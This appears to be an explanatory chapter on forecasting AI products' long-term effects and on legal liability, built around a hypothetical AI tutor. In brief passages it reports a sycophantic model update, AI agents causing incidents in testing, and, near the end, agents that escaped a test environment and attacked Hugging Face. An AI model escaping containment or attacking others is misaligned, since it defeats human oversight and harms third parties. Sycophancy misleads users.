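The fall in environmental reporting is harder to explain away. Its average grade fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, though the first figure covers only four models. One developer told the researchers that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results or the law requires them.

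Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they rely on the company to disclose how much it pays its data labellers. Only 8% of developers' reports covered this kind of labour. Reuel and colleagues also left out effects on society, such as inequality and trust, because these depend on how people deploy a model, so their figures describe the easier part of an impact assessment.

A developer can also make a product look good without reporting anything false. Suppose the AI tutor has no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, and the seller measures all ten in a trial with 1,000 pupils in each group. Each result has a standard error of about 0.045 SD, and the best of the ten will average 1.54 times that, or about 0.07 SD. If the seller advertises only that result, the tutor will appear to have an effect more than twice as large as the 0.03 SD the seller predicts for earnings.

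Choosing when to stop measuring has a similar effect. In the Turkish school experiment, a seller who stopped after the practice sessions could have advertised students' gains with the ordinary chatbot and missed the fall in their exam marks.

Evidence from other fields suggests that forecasters' interests affect their forecasts. In 2005, Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared predicted and actual traffic for 210 transport projects. Passenger forecasts were too high for nine out of ten rail projects, by 106% on average. Flyvbjerg suspects that promoters exaggerated to get their projects built, although some forecasters may have been optimistic.

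In theory, competition could force developers to be candid. In models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981, buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. The seller with the best results therefore publishes them, the second-best then publishes to avoid being grouped with worse sellers, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing. This reasoning fails if buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. A school board might then reject a seller who disclosed that its product slightly weakens study habits, and buy from a rival who never tested for that effect. Sellers who expect this have a reason not to run the test.

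#### What outside checks can change

Prior registration would hold the seller to a main outcome, date and method chosen before it sees any results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied 55 large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials, only 2 (8%) did. Better standard treatment may explain some of the change, since it makes further benefits harder to achieve, but the size of the fall suggests that registration made a real difference.

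Independent evaluators can run tests that a developer would rather avoid. Under the Code of Practice, developers must usually give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to their most capable released models. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators who depend on the developer for money or future access may still be reluctant to publish unfavorable findings.

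If follow-up results were published, buyers could judge how far to trust the next forecast. If a seller's last ten predictions of test-score gains averaged twice the measured gains, a school board could halve the eleventh. Developers would also have the record of past accuracy that they are supposed to use to set their safety margins. A candid firm would benefit because its rivals' results would become public too.

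### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that outside checks can reduce but not remove. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

In 2027 the school board could drop the AI tutor with a few months' notice. By 2035 it may have hired fewer mathematics teachers, stopped buying textbooks and designed its courses around the tutor. If researchers then find that the tutor weakens study habits, the board will need years to rebuild what it gave up.

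The dilemma does not always hold. Harms can be foreseen early, as when public-health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale. People had good evidence but failed to act on it, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. Late change is also possible. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though manufacturers around the world used them.

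AI software can be unusually easy to change. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its sycophantic update within three days. But people's responses to the software, such as dismissing teachers, are much harder to reverse. Developers also can't recall a model once they have published its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can detect quickly and correct cheaply.

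### Predicting first or releasing in stages

A staged release follows that advice. The developer starts with a few users, monitors the effects and expands access only if the results are good. Examples in the Code of Practice include limiting a model to vetted users at first and holding back its weights.

Suppose 10,000 pupils a year could use the AI tutor for ten years. After costs and discounting, there is a 60% chance that it is worth $3,000 per pupil and a 40% chance that it does $4,000 of harm. The average is

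0.6 × $3,000 − 0.4 × $4,000 = $200 per pupil,

so giving the tutor to all 100,000 pupils from the start has an expected value of $20 million. The board could instead run a one-year pilot with 1,000 pupils, then use the results to decide about the other nine year groups.

| How often the pilot gives the right answer | Expected value of starting with the pilot |
|---|---|
| Always | $162 million |
| 75% of the time | $86 million |
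| 50% of the time (no better than chance) | $18 million |

A fairly reliable pilot is worth more than four times as much as immediate deployment, because it lets the board avoid most of the possible harm. But if the pilot is useless, immediate deployment is slightly better, because a pilot makes most pupils go without a tutor that helps on average for the first year.

Staging therefore works best for effects that appear early and that the board can stop by withdrawing the product. A one-year pilot can show whether pupils do worse in an exam taken without AI, especially if the board chooses the pilot schools at random, but it is far too short to measure their later earnings. Monitoring can also mislead if the early and later effects go in opposite directions, as with Facebook's lower-quality feed.

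A pilot is also likely to miss rare harms. If the tutor gives dangerous advice to one pupil in 10,000, a pilot with 1,000 pupils has a 90% chance of finding no cases. Even if it finds none, the true rate could be up to about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), or 300 cases if all 100,000 pupils use the tutor.

#### When the choice can't be reversed

Prediction matters more when the board can't reverse its decision. Suppose the seller offers only a ten-year contract that the board can't cancel. Signing it now still has an expected value of $20 million. But if a neighbouring district's results will reveal in a year whether the tutor works, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × $270 million, or $162 million, because the board would sign only if the tutor worked. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible project can be a mistake for this reason even when its expected benefits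 exceed its costs. Waiting helps only if the board can learn whether the tutor works from another district or in some other way.

If a harm is both severe and irreversible, it may be too late to learn from the first case. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that might help someone start a pandemic. If publishing them would bring $1 billion of extra benefits and the pandemic would cost $1 trillion, the release is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a pandemic by less than 1 in 1,000. A risk label such as "unlikely" is too vague to show whether the increase is that small. The developer has to rely on tests and predictions made before the release, and the audits give little reason to trust predictions of events without precedent. Keeping the weights private while others test the model is then the safer choice, because the developer can still publish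 them later but can't take them back once they are public.

Critics of caution point out that delay can do permanent harm too. If the tutor is beneficial, the pilot costs the 9,000 pupils left out in the first year $3,000 each, or $27 million in total, and they can't repeat seventh grade. With a medical system, patients might die while regulators wait for more data. These losses are a strong argument against long delays when the possible harm is modest and the board can stop it, but a much weaker one when the possible harm could outweigh many years of benefits.

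The board can't accurately predict the tutor's effect on adult earnings or observe it in a pilot. It can still predict which early problems would be most worrying, write down what results would make it stop, and then measure those problems in the pilot. It can also sign one-year contracts and keep enough mathematics teachers to manage without the tutor. That costs money every year, but it lets the board withdraw the tutor if bad results emerge in 2035.

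## Using impact estimates to assign legal liability

Withdrawing the tutor in 2035 would protect later pupils but would not help those who had already used it. Pupils who believe it harmed them can sue the seller. They would usually have to prove that the seller was negligent (careless) or its product defective, and that this caused them a kind of harm the law compensates. To prove negligence, they would also have to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen such harm.

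A long-term estimate can help prove foreseeability even if it never comes true. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm times its size. Suppose the seller's analysts saw a 5% chance that the tutor would do $100 million of damage, and a $2 million redesign would have removed the danger. The expected damage was $5 million, so by Hand's test the seller should have paid for the redesign. The pupils' lawyers need to show only that the 5% was a sensible reading of the evidence at the time.

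Courts also rely on long-term forecasts to set damages. When an accident disables a child, an economist estimates what the child would have earned over a lifetime. If the tutor cost a pupil 3% of a $60,000 salary each year for forty years, then at the start of the career the lost earnings would be worth about $49,000 at a 2% discount rate and $31,000 at 5%. Judges tolerate rough figures like these once a claimant has proved an injury, because uncertainty about the size of the loss is a poor reason to award nothing.

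Courts are much stricter about cause. In 1976 a California appeals court rejected a claim by a high-school graduate who could read only at a fifth-grade level. It held that the school owed him no legal duty of care in teaching, partly because so many things outside the classroom affect whether a child learns to read. Other American courts have mostly followed it. Someone suing a software company might find it easier to establish a duty of care, but would face the same problem in proving cause.

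### The chance that an exposure caused one person's harm

In most civil cases the claimant has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. Suppose a trial finds that 13% of tutored pupils fail their final mathematics exam, against 10% of the others. The relative risk (RR), which is the risk with the tutor divided by the risk without it, is 1.3. Of every thirteen tutored pupils who fail, ten would have failed anyway. The probability that the tutor caused a particular failure is therefore

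(RR − 1)/RR = 0.3/1.3 = 23%.

Any pupil who failed and sues on this evidence alone will lose, even though the tutor caused nearly a quarter of the failures. The probability that the tutor caused a particular pupil's failure exceeds 50% only when the relative risk exceeds 2. Some American courts use this threshold as a test. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, because the claimants' evidence did not show that it more than doubled the risk.

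The 50% rule can make a company pay too little or too much. If 100,000 pupils use the tutor and 13,000 fail, 3,000 of them because of it, the seller pays nothing, because the probability that the tutor caused any one pupil's failure is only 23%. If the relative risk were 2.5, 25,000 would fail, 15,000 of them because of the tutor. That probability would then be 60%, so the seller would have to compensate all 25,000, including the 10,000 who would have failed anyway.

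The formula assumes that the relative risk comes from a fair comparison, ideally a randomised trial, and that the tutor never prevents a pupil from failing. If, among 100 users, the tutor saved all ten pupils who would have failed without it and made thirteen others fail, the trial would still show failure rates of 13% with the tutor and 10% without it, but the tutor would have caused every failure among its users. Without the second assumption, 23% is only a lower limit, and the true figure could be as high as 100%.

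For diseases, timing matters too. Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in 1988 that the formula counts only extra cases. If a chemical causes cancer at 55 in someone who would otherwise have developed it at 70, a study of cases up to age 75 finds no extra case, even though the person lost fifteen healthy years.

The formula also treats the claimant as an average user. An average risk ratio of 1.3 could mean that the tutor quadruples the risk of failure for one pupil in ten and has no effect on the rest. If a pupil in that vulnerable tenth fails, the probability that the tutor caused it is 75%, compared with zero for the other pupils. Evidence about who is vulnerable can therefore help a claimant more than a precise average.

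The average is also hard to estimate precisely. With 1,000 pupils in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk would run from about 1.02 to 1.66, which corresponds to a probability of causation between 2% and 40%.

### Remedies for delayed and untraceable harm

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on proving causation when those rules would leave a whole group of victims without compensation. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed pregnant women DES, a synthetic hormone meant to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters later developed a rare cancer. The link between the drug and the cancer was strong, but about 200 companies had sold DES, and few daughters could prove which company's pills their mothers had taken decades earlier.

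In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy sue the makers of a substantial share of it. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved it had not made the pills, so a firm with 10% of sales would pay 10%. New York's highest court went further in 1989 and refused to release a company even if it could prove that a particular mother had taken another firm's pills. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had done. Courts in Illinois and Iowa rejected this approach, and few courts have extended it to other products, which are seldom as interchangeable as DES pills.

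Market-share liability would not help the tutor's pupils much, because school records will usually show which product a pupil used. The difficulty is proving that any product caused the failure.

Proportional liability deals with that difficulty. The seller would pay each of the 13,000 failed pupils 23% of their loss, which adds up to the cost of the 3,000 failures it caused. British nuclear employers and unions have run a scheme of this kind since the 1980s. A worker with cancer gets a quarter of the full payment if the probability that radiation caused it is between 20% and 30%, half if it is between 30% and 40%, three-quarters if it is between 40% and 50%, and the full payment if it is above 50%.

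Courts have moved in this direction only in certain kinds of cases. Many American states let patients recover damages from doctors who reduced their chance of survival, even if that chance was already below half. In Britain, the House of Lords ruled in 2002 that workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, could sue any employer that had materially increased their risk. In 2006 it limited each employer's liability to its own share of the damages, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months.

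Critics object that proportional payments go mostly to people the product didn't harm, while those it did harm get 23% of what they lost. Proportional liability also requires more precise estimates than the ordinary rule. If the relative risk is somewhere between 1.02 and 1.66, every claim fails the ordinary rule's 50% test, so the uncertainty doesn't matter. Under proportional liability, the seller could owe anywhere from 2% to 40% of the pupils' losses.

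Time limits on lawsuits are a separate obstacle. New York's limit used to run from the exposure, so many DES daughters lost the right to sue before they knew they were ill. In 1986 the state changed the limit to run from the discovery of the injury and, for one year, reopened expired claims over DES, asbestos and a few other substances.

### Climate attribution in court

Climate scientists use the same formula as epidemiologists. They run climate models with and without human emissions, compare how often a heatwave of a given severity occurs in each, and calculate the share of the risk that the emissions added. In 2004, Peter Stott and colleagues concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a heatwave like Europe's in 2003, the level the 50% test requires.

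That result covers all human emissions, but a lawsuit must attribute harm to a particular defendant. In 2025 Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin traced losses from extreme heat to individual companies. They estimated that emissions linked to Chevron had cost the world economy between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020, a more than fourfold range.

Courts have become more open to climate liability claims but have not yet awarded much. In 2009 a federal judge dismissed a suit by the Alaskan village of Kivalina, partly because the village couldn't trace its coastal erosion to particular emitters. In a German case, a Peruvian farmer asked the energy company RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, to match the company's estimated share of industrial emissions. In May 2025 the court in Hamm held that large emitters could be liable in principle,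 but rejected his claim because experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at only about 1%.

American cities and states have been suing oil companies over climate change since 2017, but most of the arguments have been about which courts can hear the cases and whether federal law blocks them, so judges have seldom examined the science. In 2024, Vermont and New York passed laws that charge fossil-fuel companies for climate costs in proportion to their past emissions. The federal government and industry groups sued to block both laws.

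### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The table applies the main rules to an AI tutor that first goes on sale in Europe in September 2027.

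| Question | Rule | The tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a product? | Software counts, except free open-source software from outside commerce | Covered |
| Which harms count? | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and loss of private property or data | Depression may count, but lower pay by itself does not |
| How soon must a victim sue? | Within three years of when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable | Depends on the pupil |
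| When does the right to sue end? | Ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear | September 2037 or September 2052 |

The limit on the kinds of harm excludes most of what a long-term impact estimate describes. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) states that financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not create liability on their own. A pupil who discovered in 2047 that the tutor had lowered her earnings would have no claim under the directive unless the loss resulted from an injury to her health. The preamble also treats AI providers as manufacturers but excludes "information" from the definition of a product, so companies may argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information rather than a product.

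The directive makes it easier to prove liability for the harms it covers. If the claimant shows a defect and suffers the kind of damage that typically results from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. The directive does not define "likely", but a probability of 23% would be hard to call likely.

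European courts have been allowed to infer causation or a defect without direct proof. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2017 ruling, *Sanofi Pasteur*, in which the EU's Court of Justice let national courts infer that a vaccine had caused an illness from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. In a 2015 case, the Court allowed a pacemaker to be treated as defective because models of its type failed unusually often, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. An estimate of how often one version of an AI system causes harm could be used as similar evidence of a defect, since every user of that version has the same software.

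A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. That time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, which lasts as long as it can supply updates. A study published in 2032 could therefore weaken the defence for an AI tutor sold in 2027 that the manufacturer can still update. The defence depends on what science could have revealed, so a company can't rely on its own failure to read the research.

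A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue AI companies for negligence. Proposed by the European Commission in 2022, it would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. Calls for a replacement have grown since AI agents began causing incidents during testing. Supporters include Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Lawmakers were still divided in October 2026, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). For now, negligence claims depend on each country's own law.

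### Suits over social media and chatbots

American juries have begun to hold technology companies liable for slow psychological harm, although researchers still disagree about how much social media harms adolescents on average. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

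The average effect matters less in a case like this than in a scientific review. Under California law, the jury decides whether the company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in one person's harm, and it can base that decision on her history and medical records without stating a probability. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about other users. In a second Los Angeles case, Meta settled with an 18-year-old during jury selection, while she and a 16-year-old continued their claims against Snap, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026).

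States have obtained far larger sums, partly because they can avoid the question of what caused each child's problems. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the law thousands of times, and each violation added to a penalty of $375 million. In August the judge ordered another $567 million to address harm to young people. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) also reports that Meta agreed that month to pay dozens of other states up to $18 billion, which ended a federal trial in its second week. A settlement reflects what both sides feared from a verdict, so it doesn't measure the harm.

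The states are now using similar arguments against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and damage to critical thinking. The last of these resembles the tutor's possible effect on study habits, but a state can sue over a false safety claim without waiting twenty years to measure the harm. Texas has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer-protection law (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). None of the state cases has reached a verdict. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen suits by private individuals, who will have to prove that ChatGPT harmed them personally.

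California sued OpenAI in November over its testing of AI models. In July 2026, AI agents running on the company's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", citing OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. No court has yet tested these allegations, but they show how a company's published forecasts can become evidence against it.

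### Charging for harm before it happens

Suing after the harm works badly if the company can't pay. The asbestos producer Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982, and the trust that took over its debts has paid many victims about 5% of the value of their claims. The company that sells the tutor may not exist in 2047. The European directive allows but doesn't require member states to compensate victims of insolvent companies through special schemes, preferably without public money.

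The threat of a lawsuit also has little effect on a company that could cause far more damage than it could pay for. For example, a developer worth $10 billion might have a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year. Since the developer can lose at most $10 billion, its expected payment is only $1 million a year, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

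One response is to require insurance. American nuclear operators must insure each site and contribute to a shared pool after an accident, which together provide about $16 billion. An insurer has money at stake in its forecast and can demand safer practices before it offers cover. But a trillion-dollar loss would exceed the capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Insurers also base prices on past claims, and there are few for AI. One faulty model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

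The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In the example above, the developer isn't charged for $99 million a year of expected harm. If such near misses happen once every ten years, the punitive damages for each would have to be $990 million to make up the difference. The advantage is that the developer pays while it still exists and can reduce the bill by making its systems safer.

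But a court would have to know how likely the disaster was. If it put the chance at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the bill would rise to $9.9 billion, nearly everything the developer has. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the actual damages would rarely be constitutional, so a near miss that did $5 million of damage could usually support only about $45 million. The proposal also doesn't cover gradual harms, such as a slow decline in study habits, because they produce no near misses.

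Regulators could charge a fee for gradual harms. The United States taxes childhood vaccines 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents and uses the money to compensate injured patients, who don't have to prove fault. Officials can check the tax by comparing the fund with the claims it pays, but they couldn't check a fee on an AI tutor that way for decades. If the tutor has a 10% chance of costing each pupil $49,000 over a career, the fair fee is $4,900, more than double its $2,000 price. At a 1% chance, the fee is $490. No forecaster has a record that would justify choosing one probability over the other, yet that choice would decide whether the product could be sold.

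A deposit would make such an error less costly. Mining companies often have to post a bond before they dig and get it back once they have restored the land. The seller of an AI tutor could post a similar bond and recover it in stages, as pupils pass exams without AI and finish school. Tying up money for years favours large companies over small ones, but the seller would lose the money only if evidence of harm appeared.

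### Hindsight and the incentive not to know

People who know a disaster happened tend to think it was predictable. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 with a story about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged the decision in advance thought the precaution was worth taking. More than half of those who knew a flood had followed thought the city was negligent to skip it, and instructions to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

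A dated forecast can protect a careful developer from hindsight bias. If the developer recorded in 2027 that independent forecasters saw a 1% chance of serious harm, a jury in 2040 can use that estimate, which is a better guide than its own hindsight. But a forecast can also make jurors angrier. In experiments published in 2000, Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors didn't give companies credit for weighing the costs and benefits of a safety measure before rejecting it, and could punish them more heavily for having done so.

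Companies may then decide not to study their products' effects. According to a court filing that Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta stopped a research project after people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. Meta said the study's method was flawed. Whatever Meta's reason, a lawyer could sensibly warn the tutor's seller that a twenty-year study of its pupils would be expensive and might become the main evidence against the company.

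The law reduces this incentive by holding companies responsible for harms they should have known about. Under the European directive, a court also presumes that a product is defective if its maker fails to hand over relevant evidence. Neither rule works well when only the company has the data. If the seller never links its usage logs to exam results, it has no findings to hand over, and outside scientists can't discover any harm without those logs.

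To discourage pilots from hiding mistakes, the United States has let them report errors confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. A legislature could offer AI developers similar protection. If a company registered a long-term study and published the results, its own forecasts could not be used to prove negligence. Victims could still use the study's results to prove that the company's system caused the harm, but they would lose some of their best evidence that the company foresaw it. The protection is therefore worth offering only if the developer would not otherwise have done the research.
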